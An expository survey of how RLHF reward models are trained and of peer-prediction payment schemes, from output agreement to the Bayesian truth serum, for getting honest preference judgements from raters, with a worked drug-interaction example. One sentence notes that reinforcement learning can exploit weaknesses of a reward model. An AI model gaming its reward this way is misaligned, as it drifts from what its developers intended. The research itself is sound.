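# Eliciting preference data for reward models from raters who hold private information

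## How human judgements train a reward model, and what raters know that developers do not

A reward model is a program that gives a numerical score to each output of a language model. Developers train it on the judgements of paid raters, who read outputs and choose the better ones, and then use its scores to train the language model further. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It depends on judgements that the developer often cannot check. A pharmacist comparing answers about two medicines may see that one gives dangerous advice, but the developer sees only which answer she chose.

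Economists and computer scientists have designed payments for situations like this one, where someone wants to learn what other people know but has no answer key to check their reports against. Most of these designs pay each person according to how their report relates to other people's reports, an approach called *peer prediction*. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025) list aligning AI systems with human preferences among the tasks that need reliable human feedback of this kind. Theorists call the people who report "agents", and the AI industry calls them "annotators" or "labelers". The word *rater* covers both.

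### From a choice to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, which set the pattern for later work. The team hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, the reward model scored the language model's outputs, and the team used reinforcement learning to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

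*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example of a comparison from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. A user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change, so the user should check a recent source. The rater preferred the Ramaphosa answer. The training data includes the prompt $x$, the winner $y_w$ and the loser $y_l$, but not the rater's reason for the choice.

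To get from many such triples to scores, developers use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It sets the probability that a rater prefers one output to another by the difference between their scores:

$$\Pr(\text{the rater picks } y_w \text{ over } y_l) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}} = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \text{where } \Delta = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score of output $y$ for prompt $x$, $\Delta$ is one output's lead in score over the other, and $\sigma$, the sigmoid function, turns any number into a probability. Two outputs with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Conversely, if a share $p$ of raters prefers an output, its fitted lead is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the log odds.

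A reward model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding ten points to every score changes no prediction, so comparisons alone cannot fix the zero point. Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting the scores until the answers their contractors had written averaged zero.

Training means finding the scores under which the observed choices are most probable. For each comparison the developer computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the current reward model gives to the rater's actual choice:

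$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the reward model's adjustable parameters. The loss is 0.31 when the model scores the preferred output one point above the other, and 1.31 when it scores it one point below, which leads to a larger change in the parameters. For InstructGPT, each contractor ranked between four and nine outputs per prompt. Nine outputs yield 36 pairs, and the team averaged the loss over all the pairs from the same prompt.

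In the reinforcement learning stage the developer looks for the language model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The second term penalises drift from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the language model as it stood before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures the drift, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, training can exploit weaknesses of the reward model instead of improving the answers. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on 31,000 prompts with no human labels, so no human checks at this stage for errors that raters missed earlier.

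Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimisation. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that this only makes the reward implicit. The method uses the same comparisons and the same Bradley–Terry probability, so it depends just as much on honest raters.

When raters withhold what they know, the reward model can score a faulty output above a correct one. Suppose one of two outputs contains an error that 70 out of 100 raters notice. Those 70 choose the other output, and the remaining 30 choose the faulty one because it reads better. The correct output's fitted score is then higher by $\log(70/30) = 0.85$. If half of the raters who noticed the error keep it to themselves and choose the smoother text, the split becomes 35 to 65 and the difference becomes $-0.62$.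 The developer then trains the language model towards the error, even though most of the raters noticed it.

### What a rater may know

Developers do not need human raters for every comparison. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes how, in mathematics, they can build comparisons automatically by pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one. Raters matter where no program can judge the answers, and there they may have at least three kinds of knowledge that developers lack.

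Specialist knowledge is the clearest example. *Style Over Substance* (2023) compared crowd workers with experts as judges of answers that ranged from correct to full of factual errors. The experts were good at spotting the errors, though not perfect. On accuracy, the crowd workers gave short correct answers a rating of 963 and short answers with several major factual errors a rating of 955. These are Elo ratings, which summarise the results of pairwise contests; on the usual scale, an eight-point gap means the higher-rated type of answer wins about 51% of direct comparisons. *Style Over Substance* concludes that developers should stop using crowd workers for this. Another interpretation is that a pool of raters may contain a few people who know a great deal, but averaging hides their judgements.

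Raters also know local and personal facts. A South African knows who her president is without looking it up. A developer could easily check that, but would have more trouble finding out a village clinic's opening hours or whether a phrase is an insult in a certain town. The most private fact of this sort is what the writer of a prompt wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their contractors had not written the prompts and could interpret them differently from the users who had. When an application shows its own user two answers and asks her to choose, the rater wrote the prompt and is the only person who knows exactly what she meant.

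Raters can also acquire private information by checking an answer, for example by running a search, executing code or looking up a dose. *CriticEval* (2024), a benchmark of how well language models criticise answers, urged its annotators to verify factual content through internet searches because GPT-4 sometimes missed factual errors or invented facts. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), a study in which crowd workers marked outputs for particular kinds of error, found that refusals are straightforward to detect, while checking for factual errors takes significantly more effort.

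The developer can verify only some of what raters know. To confirm a pharmacist's objection, it would have to hire another pharmacist, and to confirm a search, it would have to repeat the search. Developers do this for a small sample of comparisons, but doing it for every comparison would make the first rater redundant. For some facts, such as what a user had in mind, the developer has no source to check.

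The format of the data makes the problem worse by discarding information. Lambert describes an early interface from the AI company Anthropic with an eight-point preference scale and room for written notes, and adds that developers still reduce the answer to a binary signal before training. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) treat this loss as an incentive problem in its own right. They argue that a rater has to compress a rich private impression into a coarse ranking, and that existing payment schemes give her no reason to do so faithfully.

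Disagreement between raters is only weak evidence that one of them knows something the other doesn't. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. When two disagreed, one may have noticed an error the other missed, read the prompt differently, preferred a different style, or guessed, and the recorded preferences don't show which.

### Why a rater might keep quiet

Checking takes effort, and a rater on a fixed fee earns the same without it. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), the researchers spent almost £800 on crowd workers, filtered the participants beforehand, ran several pilots and offered a bonus for passing an attention check designed to be simple and visible. Only 24% passed, while two language models given the same check both passed. The paper concludes that crowd workers are unsuitable for tasks with long inputs and potentially subjective judgements.

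Other results are much better. Crowd workers in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* saw two outputs at a time and rated a planted decoy below the other output in over 97% of cases. The difference in how much raters had to read may explain much of the gap. But neither figure measures the effort that matters most for private information, such as the search that would turn up a wrong dose. A rater can skip that search and still spot a decoy at a glance.

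A rater may also withhold what she knows for fear that her work will be rejected. If she notices something most raters miss, her judgement will differ from theirs. When the developer discards work that departs from the majority, or stops hiring the people who produce it, she does better to report what she expects the others to report. This incentive is strongest for the raters whose knowledge is rarest.

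Finally, some raters have a stake in the result. Rawat lists labelers who are inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated, and stresses that feedback is "elicited through a mechanism, not passively observed". Someone who wants a language model to favour a political party or recommend a product can misreport on purpose. Payments probably influence such a rater less than a lazy one, since a few cents per comparison can more easily make up for a minute's boredom than override a conviction.

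### Which gap in knowledge payments can close

Raters can also know less than the language model they are judging. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, addresses systematic human error under the assumption that the model has more expertise than its judges. For example, a person may be unable to tell whether code will run just by reading it. The institute also assumes that each output has a quality that is knowable in theory. It too describes the task as mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with finding rules under which people with different information and aims produce a good result. Its proposals include weighting judgements by confidence, letting raters discuss a case before judging it, and having AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge.

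The two gaps can occur together, since a pharmacist may know more than the developer about one drug interaction and less than the model about another. Payments for honesty can encourage her to report what she knows and to look up what she doesn't, but they can't provide knowledge that no rater has. If every rater misreads the code in the same way, their honest reports will agree on the wrong answer.

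Some judgements express *personal taste*, meaning what a rater happens to like, rather than information about a fact that others could be right or wrong about. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. One reader likes the rhymes of the first, another likes the looser lines of the second, and neither is mistaken. But when a pharmacist says that an answer overlooks a drug interaction, her report is evidence, and another pharmacist's report should make her more or less confident. The difference matters for payments, because scoring one rater against another makes sense if both are judging the same fact but is much harder to justify if they merely like different things. Some responses may reflect neither information nor taste. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*,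 argue that people often produce answers without holding any opinion. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

### A drug-interaction example, and the vocabulary of the field

Suppose a language model answers a question about whether a patient may take two particular medicines together. Such answers are flawed with probability 0.2. A rater finds a flaw with probability 0.7 if the answer is flawed, and mistakenly finds one with probability 0.1 if it is sound, perhaps because she misreads a sentence or relies on an outdated reference. Raters work separately, so their findings are independent of one another given the quality of the answer.

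What a rater privately observes is her *signal*, here either "I found a flaw" or "I found none". What she tells the developer is her *report*. An honest rater's report equals her signal. The *prior* is the joint probability distribution of the answer's quality and the raters' signals before anyone has looked at the answer, and in this example the three numbers 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 determine it completely. For 1,000 such answers, each examined by one rater, the prior gives these expected counts:

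| | Rater finds a flaw | Rater finds none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Sound answers | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

So 22% of raters find a flaw, and 22% report one if everyone is honest. A rater who finds a flaw should put the probability that the answer is flawed at 140/220, or 64%, and a rater who finds none should put it at 60/780, or 8%.

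Each of them can also work out what another honest rater, a *peer*, will report about the same answer. The peer will find a flaw with probability 0.7 if the answer is flawed and 0.1 if it is sound, so:

$$P(\text{peer reports a flaw} \mid \text{I found one}) = \tfrac{140}{220}(0.7) + \tfrac{80}{220}(0.1) \approx 0.48$$

$$P(\text{peer reports a flaw} \mid \text{I found none}) = \tfrac{60}{780}(0.7) + \tfrac{720}{780}(0.1) \approx 0.15$$

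Peer prediction relies on the gap between 0.48 and 0.15. A rater's signal changes what she expects her peer to report, so a payment that depends on the peer's report can be worth different amounts to a rater who found a flaw and a rater who did not. Without that link, the payment cannot favor honest reports. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a study of how language models can assist economic theorists, describes a failed scheme for rewarding honest grades. Each grader's score was independent, by construction, of that grader's own signal, so a grader who always gave the same report would do at least as well as an honest one.

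Because 0.48 is less than one half, a rater who has just found a flaw should still expect that her peer found none. *Output agreement*, which pays a rater whenever her report matches a peer's, would therefore give her a higher expected payment if she left the flaw out of her report.

Honest reports are very useful to the developer. If two raters both find a flaw, the answer is flawed with probability 92%. If only one does, the probability is 37%, and if neither does, it is 3%. But a developer can compute these probabilities only if it knows the prior, and it usually doesn't, because it has no record of how often answers on drug interactions are wrong or how accurate its raters are.

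A *common prior* means that all raters hold the same prior, whether or not the developer knows it. A *prior-free* (or "detail-free") mechanism is a payment rule that the developer can run without knowing the prior, but it may still require the raters to share one. That is a demanding condition, since a pharmacist and a layperson are unlikely to agree on how often such answers are wrong. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies peer prediction to the evaluation and training of language models, restates the classical proof that honesty is rewarded when all participants share a prior, then calls the shared prior unrealistic and the biggest barrier to practical use.

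Each rater's payment depends on the others' reports, so whether honesty earns her the most depends on what everyone else does. Game theorists therefore look for an equilibrium. In a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, each rater's way of turning signals into reports earns her the highest expected payment, given her beliefs and what the others are doing. A mechanism is *truthful* if honesty by everyone is such an equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues point out that guarantees based on expected payment assume that a rater's satisfaction rises linearly with her score, which fails if, for example, she cares only about clearing the threshold for a bonus.

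A truthful mechanism can have equilibria other than honesty. Under many payment rules, a rater who expects all the others to report "no flaw" without opening the answer can do no better than to do the same. This is an *uninformative equilibrium*, a stable situation in which reports do not depend on signals, and *Theorist Toolbox* notes that it can pay at least as well as honesty. To address this, researchers look for *strongly truthful* mechanisms, which are truthful and also pay at least as much when all raters are honest as under any other joint strategy in some stated class. The guarantee is stronger when that class is larger.

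The last tool is older than peer prediction. A *proper scoring rule* is a payment for a probability forecast that is highest in expectation when the forecast is the forecaster's true belief. One example pays $1-(1-q)^2$ if the event happens and $1-q^2$ if it does not, where $q$ is the stated probability. If the forecaster believes the true probability to be $p$, her expected payment is

$$p\big(1-(1-q)^2\big) + (1-p)\big(1-q^2\big) = 1 - p(1-p) - (p-q)^2$$

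and she loses $(p-q)^2$ by any departure from her belief, so she should state $q=p$. Not every plausible rule has this property. Pay her $q$ if the event happens and $1-q$ if it does not, and a forecaster who believes 0.48 should state 0.

A scoring rule works only if somebody eventually observes the event being forecast. The developer may never learn whether the drug answer was flawed, but it does see what the other raters reported, so it can score a rater's forecast of those reports instead. It can ask her for that forecast directly or use a *minimal* mechanism, which asks only for her signal.

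## 1985 to 2005: from payments that need a known prior to the Bayesian truth serum

The idea of judging one person's report by another's comes from auction theory. A seller with one painting does not know how much each bidder would pay for it, and bidders normally profit from this because someone willing to pay $1,000 can try to get the painting for $700. Crémer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, built on their 1985 paper and showed that the seller can often capture all of this profit. The bidders' valuations must be correlated, so that what a bidder would pay affects what she expects the others to bid. A well-chosen auction then earns the seller as much, on average, as the seller could earn by knowing every bidder's limit beforehand.

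### Side bets with known odds

The result depends on lotteries, which are side bets that each bidder accepts on what the others will bid. The seller sets the odds so that a bidder breaks even on average if she bids honestly and loses money on average if she doesn't.

The same device works for raters. In the drug-interaction example, a rater who found a flaw expects a peer to report one with probability 0.482, and a rater who found none expects it with probability 0.146. Suppose the developer knows both numbers. It can attach a bet to the report "no flaw", under which the rater wins \$1 if her peer also reports none and pays \$5.84 if her peer reports a flaw. A rater who really found nothing breaks even on average. A rater who found a flaw and hides it expects

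$$0.518 \times \$1 - 0.482 \times \$5.84 \approx -\$2.30$$

A second bet, attached to the report "flaw", deters raters from inventing flaws. The developer can make lying as expensive as it likes by raising the stakes, and honest raters will still break even on the bets on average.

These bets work only if the developer has the right odds. If peers report flaws more readily than the developer thought, so that a rater who found nothing should expect a flaw report with probability 0.25, she loses an average of 71 cents on the first bet by telling the truth. Arya et al. (2009), in *Quasi-Robust Multiagent Contracts*, point out that Crémer and McLean treat the correlation as common knowledge when the seller designs the auction. They add that the payments grow without limit as the correlation approaches zero. Amarante (2003), in *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions*, cites a proof by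 Robert that full extraction fails if bidders dislike risk or have limited liability, meaning that the seller cannot make them pay large losses. A crowd worker who earns cents per comparison is unlikely to accept a bet that can lose her \$5.84.

Crémer and McLean themselves conceded, in a passage that Arya et al. quote, that their result seems contrary to fact. They suggested that sellers may use much simpler auctions because of the cost of gathering information, which auction models leave out. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, later showed how much the result depends on assuming that a bidder's beliefs about the other bidders determine her own preferences. For raters, this assumption would mean that anyone who sees a 48% chance of another rater reporting a flaw must have found a flaw herself. But a rater who found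 nothing could believe the same if she knows that her colleagues are prone to reporting flaws.

Robert Wilson had objected to this style of design in 1987, in *Game-theoretic analyses of trading processes*, a chapter on auctions and bargaining. He argued that participants in an auction do all know its rules, but that theorists also assume they know one another's probability estimates. He expected progress to come from "successive reductions in the base of common knowledge" that an analysis needs. *Robust mechanism design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2005) began from the same objection. For raters, such reductions would apply both to what the developer must know about the prior and to what the raters must believe in common. Most of the progress up to 2005 was in reducing what the developer must know.

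### Why paying for agreement hides rare findings

A developer that doesn't know the prior could try output agreement, which needs no probabilities. Suppose the developer pays \$1 whenever two raters' reports match. A rater who found a flaw then expects to earn 48 cents by reporting it and 52 cents by hiding it. A rater who found nothing does best by saying so, which earns an expected 85 cents.

The incentive to hide a flaw grows beyond four cents once raters suspect that others are hiding flaws too. If everyone answers "none", each rater collects the full dollar, whereas honest raters would average 77 cents. The developer expected 22% of raters to report a flaw, but it receives no reports and pays the maximum for data that contain no information about the answers.

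Output agreement works when a rater who finds a flaw has reason to think that her peer more likely than not found it too. If raters noticed 90% of flaws instead of 70%, a rater who found one would expect her peer to report it with probability 0.65, so she would earn more on average by reporting it honestly. The scheme therefore fails for flaws that are rare or hard to see, which are the ones a developer most needs its raters to report.

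### Scoring a report as a forecast

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed the fix that gave peer prediction its name. They intended it for online reviews and for referees of papers and grant proposals. They illustrate the problem with an eBay buyer who has a bad experience with a seller whose record is excellent. She still expects the next buyer to be satisfied, so a reward for agreement would lead her to keep quiet about her own experience.

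Under their method, which appeared in the journal *Management Science* in 2005, the rater still reports only her signal. The developer looks up what an honest rater with that signal would believe about a peer's report, and treats this belief as if the rater had stated it as a forecast. When the peer's report arrives, the developer scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule. One such rule, the logarithmic score, is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to whatever happened. In the drug example there are four possible scores:

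| | Peer reports a flaw | Peer reports none |
|---|---|---|
| Rater reports a flaw | ln 0.482 = −0.73 | ln 0.518 = −0.66 |
| Rater reports none | ln 0.146 = −1.92 | ln 0.854 = −0.16 |

The scores are all negative because the logarithm of a probability below one is negative, and a score closer to zero is better. A rater who found a flaw believes that her peer will report one with probability 0.482, whatever she herself reports. Her expected scores are

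$$\text{report the flaw:}\quad 0.482 \ln 0.482 + 0.518 \ln 0.518 \approx -0.69$$

$$\text{hide it:}\quad 0.482 \ln 0.146 + 0.518 \ln 0.854 \approx -1.01$$

If a rater found a flaw, hiding it gives her the best score in the more likely case, where her peer reports none. But hiding it commits her to a forecast she knows is overconfident, and the expected loss if the peer reports a flaw outweighs the expected gain if the peer doesn't. A rater who found nothing expects a score of −0.42 for saying so and −0.67 for inventing a flaw. Each rater's best reply to an honest peer is therefore to be honest, which makes the mechanism truthful.

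The argument holds for any numbers, as long as different signals lead to different beliefs about a peer. Miller and colleagues call this condition *stochastic relevance* and prove that it fails only by coincidence. Even when it holds, the incentive can be weak. In the paper's example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and buyers have a good experience 85% of the time with a good product and 45% of the time with a bad one. A buyer whose experience was bad expects −0.69 for an honest report and −0.75 for a false one, a difference of only 0.06.

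### What it costs to make raters check

The scores also reward a rater for examining the answer. Her expected score is −0.55 if she skips the check and writes "none", and −0.48 if she checks and reports honestly. Multiplying all the scores by a positive constant preserves the incentive to be honest, so the developer can enlarge this gap of 0.07 until it outweighs the effort of checking. The developer can also add a constant so that no rater ever owes money.

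The payments can be much larger than the value of the rater's time. Suppose a check takes 50 cents' worth of the rater's time. Then one point of score must be worth about \$7.20. After the developer adds enough to raise the lowest payment to zero, the highest payment is \$12.70 and an honest rater averages \$10.40. Making the added amount depend on the peer's report lowers that average to about \$3.30 without changing the rater's own incentives.

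Miller and colleagues suggest using the same multiplier against conflicts of interest, by increasing payments until honesty is worth more to the rater than whatever she gains from a false report. They note that this may also lead raters to put in more effort than the developer wants. For raters who dislike risk, they propose paying in lottery tickets, so that a better score means a better chance at a fixed prize. Scoring each rater against several peers and averaging the results also makes her pay depend less on luck.

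The choice of scoring rule affects the size of the worst payments more than it affects honesty. The logarithmic score falls towards minus infinity as the forecast probability of the event that happened approaches zero. Payments under the quadratic rule, like the one worked through in the drug-interaction discussion, are bounded.

The quadratic rule also helps when the form's categories are coarser than the rater's knowledge. Miller and colleagues show that raters will then choose the category that contains their true signal if there are only two kinds of product and a higher signal is always stronger evidence of the good kind. The developer has to create the categories by dividing the range of possible beliefs about the product, rather than the range of signals, into equal parts. Miller and colleagues left more complex cases open.

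### Everyone says "none"

This mechanism has uninformative equilibria as well as the honest one. If a rater expects her peer to answer "none" without opening the answer, she scores −0.16 by doing the same and −0.66 by reporting a flaw. Everyone answering "none" without checking is therefore an equilibrium, and it scores much better than honesty, which averages −0.48 before accounting for the effort of checking. Everyone reporting a flaw is also an equilibrium, though it scores only −0.73. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, give the method's two main limitations as uninformative equilibria, which often score higher than honesty, and the requirement that the developer know the prior.

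Miller and colleagues recognise that raters might collude. They suggest choosing each rater's peer at random after the reports are in, looking for suspicious patterns, and occasionally hiring an outside expert. They also show that with at least three raters, the developer can balance its budget by charging each rater another rater's score. The payments then always sum to zero, so collusion cannot make the whole group richer. This removes the extra pay for silence but doesn't restore a reason to prefer honesty, because raters average zero either way and silent raters avoid the work.

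### Where would the prior come from?

To fill in the table of scores, the developer needs to know how often a peer will report a flaw when a rater has found one. Miller and colleagues expected the developer to learn this from past ratings. A review site could group its old products by the share of favourable ratings they received, from 10% up to 90%, count the products in each group, and use the resulting distribution as its prior for new products.

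Witkowski and Parkes argue in *Peer Prediction with Private Beliefs* that this plan has a logical flaw. The site can use past ratings to estimate the prior only if those raters were honest without any special payment, and in that case it doesn't need the mechanism.

The drug example shows that scores meant to recover hidden flaws can reward invented ones if they are based on dishonest past reports. Suppose that past raters, on a fixed fee, hid three out of every four flaws they found. The records then show flaw reports in 5.5% of cases. After one rater reports a flaw, a second rater of the same answer does so 12% of the time, and after a "none" the second reports a flaw 5% of the time. A developer who treats these figures as accurate will base its scores on forecasts of 12% and 5%. Now a rater examines a new answer, finds nothing, and expects her peer to be honest. She believes there is a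 14.6% chance that the peer will report a flaw, which is closer to the forecast attached to "flaw" than to the one attached to "none". Her expected score is therefore −0.48 for telling the truth and −0.42 for inventing a flaw.

A developer could avoid this circularity by having experts carefully check a sample of answers and estimating the prior from their findings. The developer would need a new sample whenever the prompts or the language model changed, because the rate of flaws would change too.

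Even a correct average may not match what a particular rater believes. Miller and colleagues suggest letting raters report their own priors as well as their signals. Raters would preferably report their priors before examining the product, because afterwards they may confuse what they expected with what they saw. Witkowski and Parkes calculate that with two kinds of product and two possible signals, each rater would have to state three probability distributions and a signal, and that with three kinds of product she would have to state five distributions.

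A related difficulty affects the raters whose knowledge is most valuable. Miller and colleagues discuss an economist on a review panel who also has some idea how the panel's computer scientists will judge a proposal. She can predict their reports better than the mechanism can, and may misreport to bring the mechanism's forecast closer to her own. A pharmacist scored with the table above does better to report a flaw only if she thinks her peer will report it with a probability of at least 0.30. If she has found an interaction that she knows most raters will miss, hiding it gives her the higher expected score.

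### The Bayesian truth serum

A second line of work removed the developer's need to know the prior. Drazen Prelec of MIT had been working on the same problem at the same time, and the published version of *Eliciting Informative Feedback* cites a 2001 working paper of his. His *Bayesian truth serum* appeared in *Science* in 2004. He designed it for survey questions that have no answer key, and it asks each respondent for her own answer and a forecast of how all the others will answer. The forecasts supply the information that the developer would otherwise have to take from a known prior.

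Suppose that a large number of raters examine the same drug answer. Write $\bar x_k$ for the share of raters who give answer $k$, and $\bar y_k$ for the geometric mean of their forecasts of that share, which is the kind of average that comes from averaging logarithms. A rater who gives answer $k$ and forecasts the share $y_j$ for each possible answer $j$ receives

$$\underbrace{\log \frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k}}_{\text{information score}} \;+\; \alpha \underbrace{\sum_j \bar x_j \log \frac{y_j}{\bar x_j}}_{\text{prediction score}}$$

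where $\alpha$ is a positive number that the developer chooses. The prediction score is a logarithmic scoring rule applied to the forecast. It reaches its maximum of zero when the forecast matches the actual shares, so a rater should state what she really expects. Her answer doesn't enter it, and in a large group her forecast has no effect on her information score, so she can consider the two parts separately.

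The information score is positive if a rater's answer is more common than the raters predicted, and negative if it is less common. Prelec saw that a rater should expect her true answer to be more common than predicted. In the drug example, a rater who found a flaw expects 48% of the others to report one. She knows that those who found a flaw will forecast 48%, as she does, and those who found none will forecast 15%, so she expects a mean forecast of 31%. Her finding is evidence that flaws are easy to find here, and many of the others lack that evidence, so she should expect them to underestimate how many people agree with her.

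The actual score depends on whether the answer is flawed. If all raters are honest, a large group produces these results:

| | Share reporting a flaw | Geometric mean forecast | Information score for "flaw" | Information score for "none" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is flawed | 70% | 34% | +0.73 | −0.70 |
| Answer is sound | 10% | 16% | −0.50 | +0.10 |

A rater who found a flaw puts the probability that the answer is flawed at 0.636. Her expected information scores are therefore

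$$\text{report the flaw:}\quad 0.636 \times 0.73 - 0.364 \times 0.50 \approx 0.28$$

$$\text{hide it:}\quad -0.636 \times 0.70 + 0.364 \times 0.10 \approx -0.41$$

Under output agreement, the same rater gained by hiding the flaw she had found. Here she expects 0.69 more for reporting it than for hiding it, even though she still thinks most of her peers found nothing. A rater who found no flaw expects 0.04 for saying so and −0.40 for inventing one.

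The gap of 0.69 has a general explanation, which also covers questions with more than two answers. When the others are honest, a rater who gives a false answer loses, in expectation,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\text{quality} \mid \text{true signal} \,\big\|\, \text{quality} \mid \text{false signal}\big) \;-\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\text{peer} \mid \text{true signal} \,\big\|\, \text{peer} \mid \text{false signal}\big)$$

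The first term measures how much a rater's beliefs about the answer's quality differ between the two signals, and the second measures the same difference for her beliefs about one peer's signal. A peer's signal is a noisy indication of quality, and noise cannot move two sets of beliefs further apart, so the second term never exceeds the first. In the drug example, the two terms are 1.01 and 0.32. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) uses this principle, that processing data cannot add information, to rederive the truth serum results and to explain peer prediction in the same terms.

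The choice of $\alpha$ determines whether honest raters earn more on average than raters who make no effort. If everyone answers "none" and forecasts that everyone will, all scores are zero. Honest raters average 0.095 on the information score and −0.095 on the prediction score. With $\alpha = 1$ these cancel, so honest raters as a group also earn zero. With $\alpha = 0.5$ they average 0.047, and the developer can scale this up until it compensates them for the effort of checking. Kong and Schoenebeck caution that Prelec proved only that honesty pays at least as much as any other equilibrium, so many others may pay the same. For example, if every rater swaps "flaw" and "none" in both her answer and her forecast, all the scores stay the same. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that no prior-free mechanism can rule out this kind of tie, though they consider such a swap unnatural because raters would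 have to coordinate closely.

### What the raters must still have in common

The developer can calculate every term in the truth serum from the reports and forecasts it receives, so the mechanism is prior-free. However, it is no longer minimal, because raters must submit forecasts as well as reports, and it needs many raters. Prelec's proof assumes an unlimited number of raters, so that the observed shares equal the true ones and no single rater can move them. If only three people examine each answer, a rater's own report makes up a third of the share that determines her score. If the developer leaves her report out, the other two may both have given different answers from hers, and her score would then include the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity. Later researchers, including Witkowski and Parkes, designed versions for small groups.

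The raters also still need a common prior. Kong and Schoenebeck explain that this requires raters who receive the same signal to hold the same beliefs about the world. The proof relies on this assumption to treat a rater's answer as a sign of what that rater believes about everyone else. Wilson's complaint therefore still applies to the raters, even though the developer no longer has to know anything about their beliefs. According to MIT's *Bayesian truth serum* page, Prelec's group has since applied the truth serum to medical diagnoses, chess and political forecasts. Other researchers have tested it in experiments with people who may not share a prior.

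The pharmacist who found an obscure interaction is certain that the answer is flawed, but she expects only 10% of the crowd to report it, and she expects the crowd's forecasts to look as they would for any sound answer. By her estimate, the scores will be those in the bottom row of the table, where "flaw" earns −0.50 and "none" earns +0.10, so the truth serum gives her an incentive to tick "none". She has the same signal as a layperson who noticed a misplaced decimal point, in the sense that both would tick "flaw" if they answered truthfully, but her beliefs about the other raters are quite different. The developer might do better to offer a third option, such as "a flaw that most raters will miss". Specialists who chose it could earn a positive score if they were more numerous than the crowd had predicted, but that would require many specialists to examine the same answer.

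## 2011 to 2020: single questions, small groups and unknown priors

The Bayesian truth serum needs many raters for each question, but a developer with tens of thousands of prompts can usually afford only a few per prompt. Some researchers have tried to compensate by pooling many similar questions, which is harder when an output raises a question unlike the others, such as whether two particular medicines interact. Others therefore designed payments that work with a single question, a few raters and a prior that the developer doesn't know.

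### Three raters instead of a crowd

*A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014), a corrected version of a 2012 paper, shows that the original truth serum can reward lying in a small group. In one example, a rater has two honest colleagues, each of whom has a 76% chance of having made the same finding as she has. She expects a total score of −0.45 for telling the truth and 0.30 for lying. This happens because each measured share rests on a single report. Prelec's version for finite groups adds imaginary votes to keep shares away from zero, so with three raters the measured share is either one third or two thirds. Both are below the forecast, so her honest answer counts as surprisingly rare.

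Their *robust* truth serum asks for the same report and forecast but scores them differently. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla examine the same drug answer. To score Anna's report, the developer takes Ben's forecast $y$, the probability he gives to another rater reporting a flaw. It raises this forecast if Anna reports a flaw and lowers it if she reports none:

$$q = \begin{cases} y+\delta & \text{if Anna reports a flaw} \\ y-\delta & \text{if Anna reports none} \end{cases} \qquad \text{where } \delta = \min(y,\,1-y)$$

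The developer then scores $q$ with the quadratic rule, as if it were Anna's own forecast of Carla's report, and pays Anna the result.

With the original numbers of the drug example, in which raters find 70% of real flaws, the possible cases are as follows:

| | Ben found a flaw | Ben found none |
|---|---|---|
| Ben's forecast | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| Anna's belief about Carla, if Anna found a flaw | 0.65 | 0.32 |
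| Anna's belief about Carla, if Anna found none | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Adjusted forecast if Anna reports a flaw | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| Adjusted forecast if Anna reports none | 0 | 0 |

The two rows of beliefs show what Anna would expect of Carla if she also knew Ben's finding. Her own finding is extra evidence, so her belief is above Ben's forecast if she found a flaw and below it if she didn't. Under the quadratic rule, her expected loss is the squared distance between the adjusted forecast and her belief. The two adjusted forecasts are equally far from Ben's, so the one on the same side as her belief is always closer to it and has the lower expected loss. This isn't always true under the logarithmic rule.

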